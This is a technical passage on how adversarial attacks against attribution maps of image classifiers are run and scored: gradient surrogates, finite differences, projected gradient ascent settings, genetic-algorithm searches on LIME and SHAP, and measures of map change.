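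High confidence therefore almost eliminates the signal for an attack on the raw map. Normalising cancels the factor $1 - p_1$, so in exact arithmetic confidence doesn't affect an attack on the normalised map. How far an attack can turn the normalised map depends on how evenly the runner-up classes split the remaining probability. If class 2 holds 99 per cent of it, the best perturbation of the same length turns the map by only 0.09°. In the two-unit network of the previous section, crossing a single kink turned the map by 45°.

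In 32-bit arithmetic, however, $p_i$ rounds to 1 once the odds in favour of the predicted class pass about $e^{17}$. The coefficient of $w_i$ then becomes zero while those of the other classes do not, so the map itself is wrong. At still higher confidence, the other coefficients become zero too. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, demonstrate this with attacks on predictions, which follow the same gradient. For one CIFAR-10 model, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the standard attack was ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant was enough to get a much more accurate estimate of the model's robustness. An attribution attack can do the same during its search, but not when computing the final score, because dividing the logits changes the shares $\alpha_k$ and therefore the map.

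Singla and colleagues prove a related result for a network that has many classes, predicts one with high confidence and splits the remaining probability equally among the others. The Hessian is then close to rank one, and its leading eigenvector is nearly parallel to the gradient. Nearly all of the curvature therefore affects the map's length, which normalisation discards. They also compared explanations with and without a Hessian term on 1,000 ImageNet images and found little difference at high confidence. This fits the theorem, but the explanations would also have agreed if the Hessian were simply small.

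In general, the Hessian of $-\log p_i$ has a second part besides the covariance part, $\sum_k p_k \nabla^2 S_k - \nabla^2 S_i$. In a ReLU network, this second part consists of the spikes at the borders between regions. Mehrpanah and colleagues treat it as negligible because a trained network has $p_i \approx 1$. But the covariance part also shrinks in proportion to $1 - p_i$, so high confidence alone does not make the second part small relative to it. They also cite earlier studies in which the covariance part dominates, which support the approximation better.

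None of this shows that their own attack failed. Their main experiments used Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, so the two-class problem did not arise. They also trained with Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels and tends to lower confidence. We don't know how much change the attack missed. A simple experiment could settle this by searching for perturbations of the same log-probability map through a softplus surrogate, then scoring both these and the original attack's perturbations on the original network.

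### A different gradient answers a different question

Explaining a log-probability also changes what the map means. The direction $w_i - \sum_{k \ne i} \alpha_k w_k$ is used in an existing explanation method, the weighted contrast, to show why the network predicted a class rather than the most likely alternatives. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge, 2025) repeated the original tests of this method. On nine ImageNet networks, small changes to the image along the contrastive map raised the class's probability and the accuracy, while changes along the logit map mainly raised the logit.

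They also took bird photographs in which the network gave a second species a probability above 0.1, and blurred everything except the regions with positive scores for that species. Its probability relative to the leading species rose from 0.29 to 0.46 with logit-based maps and to 0.76 with contrastive maps. These figures are for GradCAM, which scores regions using a late layer of the network. The two kinds of map pick out different evidence, so a robustness score for one does not apply to the other, and a product that displays logit maps still needs to be tested with an attack on logit maps.

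### Networks whose logits are already curved

*Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) lists ReLU, leaky ReLU, max-pooling and residual connections as the components that keep a network piecewise linear. Batch normalisation also does so at test time, when its averages are fixed. An ordinary ResNet-50 is therefore piecewise linear, and the zero-Hessian problem applies to it fully.

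An attack on a standard vision transformer needs no surrogate, because three of the model's components give the logits non-zero second derivatives. The usual activation, GELU, is a smooth relative of ReLU, softmax attention computes weights that vary smoothly with the input, and layer normalisation divides by a standard deviation that also depends on the input. Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced GELU with ReLU in most of their transformers to isolate the effect of the activation. Attention and layer normalisation still give these models non-zero second derivatives, but the attack's gradient omits the jumps at the ReLU kinks, as it does in other ReLU networks.

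### Finite differences

A finite difference replaces a derivative with the change over a step of real length $h$. An attack on the input gradient needs the product of the Hessian with a vector $v$, here scaled to length one:

$$Hv \approx \frac{\nabla S_c(x' + hv) - \nabla S_c(x')}{h}.$$

This takes one gradient evaluation in addition to the one at $x'$, whereas Dombrowski and colleagues note that computing the full Hessian takes one backward pass per pixel. It also works on the original ReLU network, because a finite step can cross from one linear region into another.

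In the two-unit network of the previous section, the attacker started at $(1, 0.9)$ and wanted to increase the second entry of the map, which requires $Hv$ with $v = (0, 1)$. A finite-difference step of $h = 0.05$ stays inside the starting region and gives the estimate $(0, 0)$, while $h = 0.2$ crosses the kink and gives $(-3.54, 3.54)$. A signed step of 0.1 using the second estimate leads to $(0.9, 1.0)$, the same point that the softplus surrogates found.

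For a smooth function there is a standard way to choose $h$. *Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization* (2026) describes the two competing errors: the error of the approximation grows with $h$, while noise in the evaluations grows by a factor of $1/h$. If $M$ bounds the second derivative, along the step, of the quantity whose difference is taken, and each evaluation is off by at most $\eta$, the total error is at most

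$$\frac{Mh}{2} + \frac{2\eta}{h},$$

which is smallest at $h = 2\sqrt{\eta/M}$. With $M = 1$ and a rounding error of $10^{-7}$, that is about 0.0006.

This recipe fails for ReLU logits, where $M$ is zero inside a region and infinite at a border, so the relevant scale is the distance to the borders. For a unit with pre-activation $z(x)$ and threshold $b_z$, *Effects of Data Geometry in Early Deep Learning* (2023) gives this distance as $|z(x) - b_z| / \|\nabla z(x)\|$, and reports that the expected distance to the nearest border is inversely proportional to the number of units. In a large network even a tiny step may cross a border, but one unit usually accounts for very little of the gradient. A useful $h$ therefore has to cross enough borders to represent the neighbourhood the attack is about to enter. The attack's step length is a sensible starting value. A much larger $h$ would cross borders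 beyond the perturbation radius.

Researchers who use finite differences in training have reached a similar view. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) describes the step size $h$ as controlling the scale over which the method limits changes in the gradient. *Second Order Optimization for Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability* (2020) argues for relatively large steps, citing evidence that penalising very local curvature gives less robust models.

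A central difference evaluates the gradient on both sides of $x'$ and divides the difference by $2h$. For smooth functions its error falls with $h^2$ instead of $h$, but it requires another gradient. *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021) timed the alternatives for a training penalty that involves second derivatives with respect to the weights. The same experiment took 3 hours 14 minutes with forward differences, 4 hours 27 minutes with central differences and 8 hours 40 minutes with automatic differentiation, and accuracy was nearly the same in preliminary comparisons. The timings suggest that an attacker would have time to try several values of $h$, but they don't show which would give the strongest attack.

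The shortcut works only because $H$ is symmetric, since the attack needs the transposed derivative of the map. The derivative of an integrated gradients map lacks that symmetry, so the attacker has to multiply $v$ by the difference between input and baseline, estimate a Hessian product at each point of the path, weight it by the point's position, and add the average gradient times $v$. If even the model's gradients are unavailable, the attacker has to use a derivative-free search, which uses only the measured change in the map.

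### Too few points or samples

Software computes integrated gradients from a finite number of points and SmoothGrad from a finite number of samples. Wang and colleagues used 50 for each and ran every attack for 50 iterations, which takes 2,500 gradients per image before counting second derivatives. Searching with fewer points or samples reduces this computation. IG-NORM, a training method that penalises changes in integrated gradients, does this in its inner search, where it approximates the integral with five points under the settings that Wang and colleagues list.

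The table shows what can go wrong with the one-ReLU function from the first section, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. It gives the function's integrated-gradients score with a baseline of 0, computed as a sum over equally spaced points that end at the input.

| Points | $x = 2.4$ | $x = 2.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| 50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Exact integral | 1 | 1 |

The five-point score nearly halves between the two inputs because one point on the path moves past the kink. A search that used five points could exploit this error and return a perturbation that hardly affects the 50-point map. Completeness provides a check, because the scores here should add up to 1.

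Attacking the plain input gradient, in the hope that the same perturbation also disrupts the smoothed map, takes even less computation. Wang and colleagues tried this on 200 ImageNet images. The perturbations changed integrated gradients considerably but had much less effect on SmoothGrad. Part of that difference may be because SmoothGrad is more stable, but a perturbation designed for another map is a weak test of it.

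### Averaging the attack's gradient over noise

SmoothGrad poses another difficulty because its map depends on random draws of noise. An attacker who fixes one set of draws can find a perturbation that works for those draws, but much of the change in the map may disappear when the user's software draws new noise. Using a single new draw at each step avoids this but makes the gradient very noisy.

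Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, dealt with the same problem in classifiers that randomly transform their inputs. A single draw misestimates the gradient, so they averaged over many draws at every step, a technique called expectation over transformation. It relies on the identity

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla f(t(x))\big],$$

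where $t$ is a random transformation.

For attributions, the order of averaging matters. SmoothGrad shows the user an average map, so the attacker should average the maps first and then measure the distance. Let $\Delta$ be the change in the gradient for one draw. The average of the squared distances is

$$\mathbb{E}\|\Delta\|^2 = \|\mathbb{E}\Delta\|^2 + \mathrm{tr}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\Delta).$$

Maximising the left-hand side also rewards perturbations that merely make the gradients more variable, which the user would not see in a well-averaged map.

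Averaging does not cure the zero second derivatives of a ReLU network, but Gaussian noise offers a way around them. If $H_\sigma$ is the Hessian of the noise-blurred logit, then

$$H_\sigma v = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\epsilon^\top v)\,\nabla S_c(x' + \epsilon)\big], \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

The right-hand side contains only first derivatives, which SmoothGrad already computes. Wang and colleagues use a closely related identity to prove that more noise makes SmoothGrad more stable, and the version here follows from the same argument. For the one-ReLU function at $x = 1$ with $\sigma = 0.5$, the formula gives the correct slope of the SmoothGrad score, $-0.80$, while automatic differentiation gives zero for any number of samples. Pairing each $\epsilon$ with $-\epsilon$ turns the estimate into an average of central differences in random directions. The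 same formula can supply a gradient for attacking the plain input-gradient map, with $\sigma$ replacing $\beta$, as long as the final score is computed on the plain map.

### Run-to-run variation comes first

Before attacking a randomised explanation, an evaluator needs to know how much it varies between runs on the same unperturbed image. Let $\rho$ be the total variance of the single-draw gradients divided by the squared length of their mean. The cosine similarity between two independent SmoothGrad maps of one image, each with $n$ samples, is then roughly $1/(1 + \rho/n)$. If $\rho$ were 50, two maps with 50 samples each would have a similarity of about 0.5, and 800 samples each would raise it to about 0.94. A similarity of 0.5 after an attack on the 50-sample map would therefore be no evidence of fragility.

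The size of this variation depends on the model. In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) compared 50-sample SmoothGrad maps with maps from 100 to 800 samples on 1,735 ImageNet images. Extra samples do not change the expected map, so the differences come from sampling error. The maps were almost identical for classifiers trained to resist adversarial perturbations, but agreed less for ordinary classifiers. In one example, the pixel-level difference between 50 and 800 samples was more than five times as large for an ordinary ResNet-50 as for its robust counterpart. If an evaluation uses the same $n$ for both models, lower sampling noise could therefore look like greater resistance to attack.

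Using the same noise for the original and perturbed inputs removes much of this variation, but only independent draws show what a user who gets new noise each time would see. The baseline for independent draws is the average distance between repeated maps of the unperturbed image.

Randomness also weakens the guarantee that an attack never overstates the worst-case change. Suppose repeated maps of one unperturbed image differ by 0.20 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.02. An attack that has no effect on the map would still report about 0.245 if it kept the largest of 50 noisy measurements. Measuring the chosen perturbation again with fresh noise removes this bias.

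## How hard the attack searches: radius, steps, step size and search method

Once an attack has a usable gradient, its strength depends on how far it may move the input, how many steps it takes, how large each step is and where it starts. Papers usually list these settings in an appendix and often omit some.

### Projected gradient ascent

Most gradient-based attribution attacks are versions of projected gradient ascent. This method takes $T$ steps of size $\alpha$ to increase the change in the map, and after each step it projects the perturbation back inside the radius $r$.

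1. Choose a starting perturbation $\delta_0$, either zero or a random point inside the radius.
2. Compute the gradient $g_t$ of $D(A(x), A(x+\delta_t)) - \gamma P(\delta_t)$ with respect to $\delta_t$, where $P$ measures the change in the model's output and $\gamma$ is the weight of this penalty.
3. Turn the gradient into a step $u_t$. Common choices are its sign, $\mathrm{sign}(g_t)$, the gradient scaled to length one, $g_t/\|g_t\|_2$, and the raw gradient $g_t$.
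4. Set $\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_r(\delta_t + \alpha u_t)$, where $\Pi_r$ returns the nearest point inside the radius. Clip any pixel that has left the valid range.
5. Run the model under evaluation on $x + \delta_{t+1}$. If the predicted class is unchanged, measure the change in the map, and keep the perturbation if it is the best so far.
6. After $T$ steps, start again from a new $\delta_0$ if the budget allows. Return the best perturbation from all the runs.

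In the maximum norm, the projection limits every entry of $\delta$ to the range $[-r, r]$. In the Euclidean norm, it shrinks $\delta$ to length $r$ if $\delta$ is longer than that. Wang and colleagues adapted existing code and replaced its clipping function with a projection, so that the radius would bound the total perturbation.

Step 5 matters because ascent with a fixed step size may not increase the objective at every step. A step can overshoot a peak or cross into another class, so the last perturbation may be worse than an earlier one or may not count. Keeping the best perturbation can only raise the lower bound. This requires computing at most one extra map per step, although for a randomised explanation the best perturbation must be measured again with fresh noise. Ghorbani and colleagues kept the best image, but neither Wang and colleagues nor Mehrpanah and colleagues state which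 one they kept.

### Norm, radius and input scale

The worst-case change cannot fall as the radius grows, because every perturbation allowed at a small radius is also allowed at a larger one. An evaluator who tests several radii can therefore start each search from the best perturbation found at the previous radius, so that the reported scores never fall either.

Wang and colleagues attacked at radii of 2, 4, 8 and 16 in the maximum norm, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. They plotted the average score against the logarithm of the radius and reported the area under the curve. This avoids relying on one arbitrary radius, but two methods can have the same area even if one is more stable at small radii and the other at large ones.

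*SAFARI* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) uses a different radius for each dataset, based on how far apart the dataset's classes are. The main text gives 0.3 for MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.03 for CIFAR-10 and 0.05 for CelebA (photographs of faces). An appendix gives 0.1 for MNIST, so anyone repeating that experiment has to choose between the two values.

How much change a radius allows depends on its norm and the input scale. Mehrpanah and colleagues used a Euclidean radius of 1 on inputs standardised to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. If one standard deviation is 58 grey levels, which is typical for photographs, the whole perturbation can have a Euclidean length of up to 58 grey levels. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour image, that is 0.15 of a grey level per value. The smallest radius of Wang and colleagues lets every value move by 2 grey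 levels, for a total length of up to 776, about 13 times as long. But the Euclidean radius also lets a single value move by 58 levels, far more than the maximum-norm radius of 16 allows. Neither set of permitted perturbations contains the other, so a result for one does not carry over to the other.

Changing the input scale also changes the gradient. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, the input gradient is 255 times smaller and the Hessian 65,025 times smaller. Wang and colleagues found that their curvature penalty worked well with a scaling factor of 1 for inputs from 0 to 1, but needed a factor of a million for inputs from 0 to 255.

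Scale probably affected one of their baselines as well. They compared their method with adversarial training at a Euclidean radius of 0.25, using inputs from 0 to 255. If the 0.25 is in grey levels, as their description suggests, it allows an average change of only 0.0045 of a grey level per value on CIFAR-10, so the baseline was barely trained adversarially. They noticed that adversarial training gave much more robust attributions when they changed the data range to 0–1, where a radius of 0.25 is equivalent to 64 grey levels. The baseline's weak result may therefore be due more to the units than to adversarial training itself.

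### How far the steps can reach

Multiplying the number of steps by the step size $\alpha$ and dividing by the radius gives a quick check on any attack. When each step has length $\alpha$ in the norm that defines the radius, a search that starts at the original image can reach the full radius only if this ratio is at least 1. The table gives the ratio for published settings, assuming steps of fixed Euclidean length for the attacks of Mehrpanah and colleagues.

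| Attack | Radius | Steps | Step size | Reach ÷ radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, evaluation | 2, 4, 8 and 16 of 255, maximum norm | 50 | Not stated | – |
| IG-NORM, search during training | 8/255, maximum norm | 7 | 2/255 | 1.75 |
| Mehrpanah and colleagues, gradient maps | 1, Euclidean, standardised inputs | 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Mehrpanah and colleagues, attention maps | 1, Euclidean, standardised inputs | 50 | 0.05 | 2.5 |

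The attacks of Ghorbani and colleagues and of Dombrowski and colleagues ran for much longer, mostly between 300 and 1,500 steps.

The last two rows of the table come from the same paper. Mehrpanah and colleagues used more and larger steps for attention maps, which take their scores from a transformer's attention weights, than for gradient maps, because attention maps "often lead to smaller numbers". That is a sensible reason to strengthen an attack, but the two searches differ so much in strength that readers cannot use the results to decide which kind of map is more stable.

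### The same step size can mean three different attacks

Mehrpanah and colleagues give the step size for gradient maps as 0.01, but do not state how they turned the gradient into a step. Their released code would show which method they used. The possible methods differ enough to change what the scores mean.

Suppose each step has a Euclidean length of 0.01 and the stated radius is 1. Even if all ten steps point in the same direction, the perturbed image ends up at most 0.1 from the original, so the projection never changes it. To first order, the change in the input gradient is proportional to the distance moved, so the search could find only about a tenth of the change that the full radius permits. The score would be reported for a radius of 1 but would measure robustness only within a radius of 0.1.

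Now suppose each step uses the sign of the gradient. Every one of the 150,528 values moves by 0.01, so the length of a single step is

$$0.01 \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 3.9.$$

The first step is 3.9 long, almost four times the radius, and the projection shrinks it to length 1, or 0.0026 per value. The next step is just as long, so it largely overwrites the perturbation found so far. If the new step is perpendicular to the old perturbation, the projected result has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the new step and only 0.25 with the old perturbation. The attack uses the whole radius, but it jumps from one point on the edge to another, more like ten separate one-step attacks than one ten-step search.

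With raw gradients, the length of a step is 0.01 times the length of the gradient, which varies between images and between models. This is the worst choice for a comparison, because a training method that flattens the model can also shrink the attack's gradient. The attack then takes shorter steps on the robust model than on the ordinary one, so the strength of the search differs even though every setting is the same. Raw steps also depend on the units of the input. Moving from inputs between 0 and 1 to inputs between 0 and 255 makes the gradient 255 times smaller and the same physical radius 255 times larger, so a step with an unchanged $\alpha$ covers 65,025 times less of the radius.

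Some published scores are consistent with an attack that did not search hard enough. In their ResNet-50 experiments, Mehrpanah and colleagues measured the distance between normalised maps, on a scale from 0 to 2, after the attack and after random perturbations. For the ordinarily trained network, the average distance was 0.61 after the attack and 0.23 after random perturbations. But for the network trained with a large learning rate, the attack scored 0.10 and random perturbations 0.15. When softplus replaced ReLU after training, the scores were 0.00 and 0.13. Random perturbations should not beat a working attack at the same radius. However, the paper does not give the size of the random perturbations, and if they were larger than the attack's radius, the comparison has no bearing on the attack's strength.

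The same paper states that absolute scores may vary with the attack's settings but that overall trends remain consistent. It uses one fixed configuration for every model it compares and reports no sweep of settings to support the claim about trends.

### Step size and number of steps

Steps that are too short may keep the search from reaching the edge of its radius, and it cannot settle on a peak if they are too long. The IG-NORM search in the table reaches the edge in four steps and has three left to improve its position there. If it starts at the original image and uses signed steps, each pixel can only change by a multiple of 2/255. A search has more room to correct its position if the number of steps times the step size is two or three times the radius, and the steps can shrink as the search goes on. Croce and Hein's attacks on predictions shrink them automatically, halving the step size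 when progress stalls and returning to the best point found so far.

The number of steps an attack needs depends on the model's curvature. If we treat the Hessian $H$ as constant near $x$, a perturbation $\delta$ changes the input gradient by $H\delta$. The squared length of this change, $\|H\delta\|_2^2$, has gradient $2H^2\delta$. If the attack takes a very long step in this direction and then projects back to Euclidean radius $r$, the part of $\delta$ along each eigenvector $v_i$ is scaled in proportion to $\xi_i^2$, where $\xi_i$ is the corresponding eigenvalue. Repeating this is power iteration, a standard way to find the leading eigenvector, which is the direction of the worst-case change.

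A random start in 150,528 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any given eigenvector, and its component along the leading one is typically only 1/388 of its length. The table below gives the fraction of the worst-case change that the search finds, assuming all the other eigenvalues have the same size.

| Other eigenvalues, relative to the largest | Random start | 3 steps | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
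| 0 | 0.003 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

When one direction dominates, a random perturbation has almost no effect, but a single step finds the worst case. When the eigenvalues are closer together, the search needs more steps but gains less from them. A penalty on the largest eigenvalue, such as the one Wang and colleagues use in training, may bring it closer to the others. Ten steps could then be enough for the ordinary model but too few for the regularised one, although the resulting error would be modest in this calculation.

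Real networks can produce larger errors because the Hessian changes as the attack moves. A long search may reach a sharply curved region that cannot be detected from the starting point $x$, and no calculation at $x$ can predict how many steps that will take. The only reliable way to choose $T$ is to raise it separately for each model until the score stops rising.

### Where the search starts, and how often

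An attack that starts at the original image cannot move under many measures of change. The distance between two maps is at its minimum, zero, when the maps are identical, so if the distance is smooth there, like squared Euclidean or cosine distance, its gradient at $\delta = 0$ is zero. A softplus surrogate does not help, because the zero gradient comes from the distance, not the network. Plain Euclidean distance has a sharp point at zero and so has no gradient there, and software typically returns zero or an error.

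Starting from a small random perturbation solves the problem. Some objectives avoid it because their gradient at the original image is generally not zero. Examples are lowering the scores of the $k$ most important pixels, as Ghorbani and colleagues did, and moving the map towards a chosen target. The objective of Mehrpanah and colleagues is a Euclidean distance between normalised maps, so their search had to leave the original image before it could follow a gradient, but they do not describe how it did so.

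Restarts protect against a different failure, in which the search gets stuck at a low local maximum. If a single random start has a 10 per cent chance of leading to the best region, ten starts have a 65 per cent chance of finding it, and 44 are needed to reach 99 per cent. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Mehrpanah and colleagues report any restarts. With a fixed amount of computation, more restarts mean fewer steps per run. Ten runs of 50 steps take as much computation as one run of 500, and only a trial on the model in question can show which works better.

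The evaluator has to pick the best restart for each image before averaging. Suppose the first run changes the maps of two images by 0.2 and 0.6, and the second by 0.6 and 0.2. Each run averages 0.4, but the best perturbations found average 0.6.

### The penalty that protects the prediction

The penalty weight $\gamma$ controls how strongly the search penalizes changes in the model's output. Mehrpanah and colleagues set it to 0.0001 and multiplied it by the Euclidean distance between the two vectors of log-probabilities. They argue that $\gamma$ should be small because an image has far more dimensions than the classifier has classes.

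At that weight, the penalty does almost nothing to preserve the predicted class. If a two-class classifier moves from 99 per cent confidence in one class to 99 per cent confidence in the other, both log-probabilities change by about 4.6, so the distance is 6.5 and the penalty is 0.00065. The distance between the maps can be as large as 2, and an increase of only 0.001 would outweigh the penalty for completely reversing the diagnosis. The objective has no separate condition on the class, so the evaluator has to check each perturbed image and discard any whose predicted class has changed. Such changes may be rare at a radius this small.

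Too large a penalty keeps the search close to the original output, so it misses permitted perturbations that change the map more. The right weight depends on the scale of both terms. Wang and colleagues kept the default weights of the attack by Dombrowski and colleagues, $10^{11}$ for the map and $10^6$ for the output. With signed or normalised steps, only the ratio of the weights matters, but normalising the maps differently or replacing logits with probabilities changes the effect of a given ratio. Using a hard check on the class and trying a few values of $\gamma$ is safer than copying a weight from another paper.

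### Searching with a genetic algorithm

Some attacks do not use gradients. The simplest draws random perturbations and keeps the one that changes the attribution map most. Huang and colleagues developed a more directed search, a genetic algorithm that improves a population of candidate images over many generations. They chose it because it needs only the model's outputs and the attribution maps, so it works with any explanation method.

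1. Create 1,000 perturbed copies of the image inside the radius, using Gaussian or uniform noise.
2. Give each copy a fitness equal to the change in its map. If the predicted class has changed, make the fitness negative.
3. Choose parents at random, with a probability proportional to fitness.
4. Combine pairs of parents by exchanging a random half of their pixels.
5. Alter some pixels of the resulting children at random, keeping each child inside the radius.
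6. Form the next generation from parents and children, and repeat until the budget runs out or the fitness stops improving.

Choosing parents in proportion to fitness lets some weaker candidates survive, which keeps the population varied and makes the search less likely to settle too early. The printed formula divides each candidate's fitness by the total fitness. That would give a candidate with a changed class a negative probability, so an implementation has to shift the negative values or set them to zero.

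In a test on one CelebA image, with gradient times input as the explanation, the correlation between the original and perturbed maps levelled off after about 300 generations. Populations larger than 500 brought little improvement. Huang and colleagues saw the same general pattern on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, and chose 500 generations of 1,000 candidates. A plateau is a reason to stop, but it does not prove that the search has reached the maximum, because the candidates may have become too similar to produce anything new.

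They then compared the genetic algorithm with random sampling, giving each 500,000 samples. The table shows the maximum sensitivity (the largest Euclidean distance found between the original and perturbed maps), averaged over 100 images.

| Dataset | Input values | Random sampling | Genetic algorithm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,024 | 15.2 | 36.1 | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 38.5 | 328.1 | 8.5 |
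| CelebA | 12,288 | 11.3 | 192.2 | 17.0 |

With random sampling, CelebA appears to have the most stable maps and MNIST the second most stable. The genetic algorithm reverses their order. The models and explanations are the same in both columns, but random sampling estimated the worst case much less accurately for CelebA than for MNIST.

The genetic algorithm's fitness in this experiment was the mean squared error between the maps. For a given image, that is the squared Euclidean distance divided by the number of values, so the same perturbation maximises both. Huang and colleagues also computed a local Lipschitz score, which divides the change in the map by the distance the input moved. The genetic algorithm also found higher values of this score than random sampling did, 13.7 against 2.8 on MNIST and 65.6 against 3.6 on CelebA, but on this measure CelebA was less stable than MNIST under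 both search methods.

The reversal is a real case of a weak search changing an order, as in the invented example in the first section. It doesn't support a conclusion about digits and faces, because the datasets differ in network, radius and image size, and raw Euclidean distances between their maps are hard to compare in any case.

### Why random sampling falls behind

In the table, the advantage of the genetic algorithm grows with the number of input values. The simple model of Ghorbani and colleagues from the first section predicts such a gap, because in that model the best perturbation has $\sqrt{d}$ times the effect of a typical random one. Taking the best of 500,000 random perturbations multiplies the typical effect by about 4.75, because the most extreme of 500,000 normally distributed numbers usually lies about that many standard deviations from the mean.

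Under this model, a perfect search would beat sampling by a factor of about 7 on MNIST, 12 on CIFAR-10 and 23 on CelebA. The observed ratios of 2.4, 8.5 and 17 are lower but rise in the same order. They fit the model reasonably well, though three datasets with different networks cannot confirm it.

Extra samples help very little. Doubling the best value that sampling finds would take more than $10^{20}$ perturbations. Wang and colleagues also object to estimating maximum sensitivity by random sampling, because it may easily miss the harmful perturbations in a space as large as that of ImageNet images.

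The genetic algorithm also becomes less effective as images grow. It receives only one number per candidate, the change in the map, whereas a gradient gives a slope for every pixel. Huang and colleagues used it to reduce the average correlation between original and perturbed gradient-times-input maps to between 0.02 and 0.08 on four CIFAR-10 networks, but only to 0.16 on an ImageNet network. By this measure, the ImageNet maps were more stable. Ghorbani and colleagues found the opposite with gradient-based attacks, which were less effective on CIFAR-10. The networks and radii differ, so the comparison is not clean, but the genetic algorithm's weaker search in 150,528 dimensions is a plausible explanation.

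Huang and colleagues show that their genetic algorithm is much better than random sampling. They do not compare it with a gradient-based attack under the same conditions, so their results leave open whether it can match a well-tuned one. An evaluator can combine the two by placing the best perturbations from a gradient attack in the genetic algorithm's first generation. If the algorithm always keeps its best candidate, the combined search cannot do worse than the gradient attack alone.

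### Black-box attacks on LIME and SHAP

A black-box attack, which uses only inputs and outputs, is the practical choice for some explainers, such as LIME and SHAP. LIME runs the model on many altered copies of an input, fits a simple model, such as a linear regression, to the results, and uses its coefficients as the attribution. SHAP estimates how much each feature contributes on average when features join the input in different orders. For images, both tools first divide the picture into segments, about 40 in these experiments, and score whole segments instead of pixels. Small changes to the pixels can abruptly alter the segments, so the whole procedure has no useful gradient for an attack to follow.

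None of this affects a genetic algorithm, which can attack the finished map. It also needs no surrogate and no choice of $\beta$, and it measures every candidate on the real model. However, it is slow, because each candidate needs its own explanation and each explanation needs many runs of the model. Huang and colleagues timed 1,000 explanations on an Nvidia A100 processor. Multiplying that time by 500 generations gives the approximate time to attack one image.

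| Dataset | Gradient times input | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 seconds | 14 hours | 4 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 45 seconds | 41 hours | 36 hours |
| CelebA | 31 seconds | 103 hours | 96 hours |

Attacks on LIME and SHAP take so much computation that an evaluator will be tempted to run them for fewer generations. LIME and SHAP would then look more stable than the gradient methods only because the attack searched less.

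The attacks reduced the correlation between the original and perturbed maps to below 0.002 for both explainers on all three datasets, without changing the predicted class. Raising the number of altered copies from 50 to 500 did not protect either explainer.

Part of this damage came from the segmentation, not the model. Huang and colleagues repeated the attack on LIME, using 200 altered copies, but kept the original image's segments fixed. The lowest correlation rose from nearly zero to 0.36 on MNIST and 0.35 on CelebA, but stayed at 0.0004 on CIFAR-10. On MNIST and CelebA, much of the apparent fragility therefore came from a preprocessing step that a developer could replace without changing the network or LIME's regression.

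LIME and SHAP also use random samples, so their maps vary even when the image stays the same. A search through 500,000 noisy measurements will favour candidates whose random samples happened to lower the correlation. The experiment with fixed segments had the same kind of sampling noise, yet its average correlation on MNIST and CelebA never fell below 0.35, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the near-zero values on those datasets. Whether it explains the CIFAR-10 results remains open, and repeating the explanations of the unperturbed images would answer this with the least computation.

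## How a changed explanation is measured

After the search, the evaluator has one attribution map for the original image and one for the perturbed image, and needs a single number for how much they differ. The usual measures weight the pixels very differently, so two maps can be almost identical by one measure and unrelated by another. Some papers report the largest change found, while others report the average change or the probability of a large change.

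### Eight measures on a six-pixel map

Suppose an image has one row of six pixels and the attribution map $z = (1, 8, 6, 3, 2, 0)$. One perturbation shifts every score one pixel to the right and moves the last score to the front, which gives $(0, 1, 8, 6, 3, 2)$. Another swaps the scores of pixels 3 and 6, which gives $(1, 8, 0, 3, 2, 6)$ and moves the second-highest score to the right edge of the image. In each case, $z'$ denotes the changed map.

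Top-$k$ intersection is the fraction of the $k$ highest-scoring pixels that stay in the top $k$ after the explanation changes. If $S_k$ and $T_k$ are the sets of top-$k$ pixels before and after the change, this fraction is $|S_k \cap T_k|/k$.

Rank correlations compare the order of all $n$ pixels. Spearman's $\rho$ uses the change $d_i$ in each pixel's rank, and Kendall's $\tau$ uses the number of pixel pairs that keep their order, $n_c$, and the number that reverse it, $n_d$. Without ties,

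$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}, \qquad \tau = \frac{n_c - n_d}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

The centre-of-mass shift is the distance between the scores' centres of mass before and after the attack. The centre of mass is the average position weighted by the absolute scores, $\sum_i i\,|z_i| / \sum_i |z_i|$. In an image, each position $i$ has a row and a column.

Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle $\alpha$ between the maps $z$ and $z'$, or $1 - z\cdot z'/(\|z\|\|z'\|)$. Mehrpanah and colleagues use an angular measure, the distance between the maps after scaling each to length one, which equals $2\sin(\alpha/2)$. Mean squared error is $\frac{1}{n}\|z - z'\|_2^2$.

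Structural similarity, or SSIM, comes from image processing. It compares the means $\mu$, the variances $s^2$ and the covariance $s_{zz'}$ of the two maps:

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_z\mu_{z'} + C_1)(2s_{zz'} + C_2)}{(\mu_z^2 + \mu_{z'}^2 + C_1)(s_z^2 + s_{z'}^2 + C_2)}.$$

The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by zero. Software computes this measure in small windows and averages the results. The table uses a single window and sets both constants to zero.

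| Measure | No change | Shift | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
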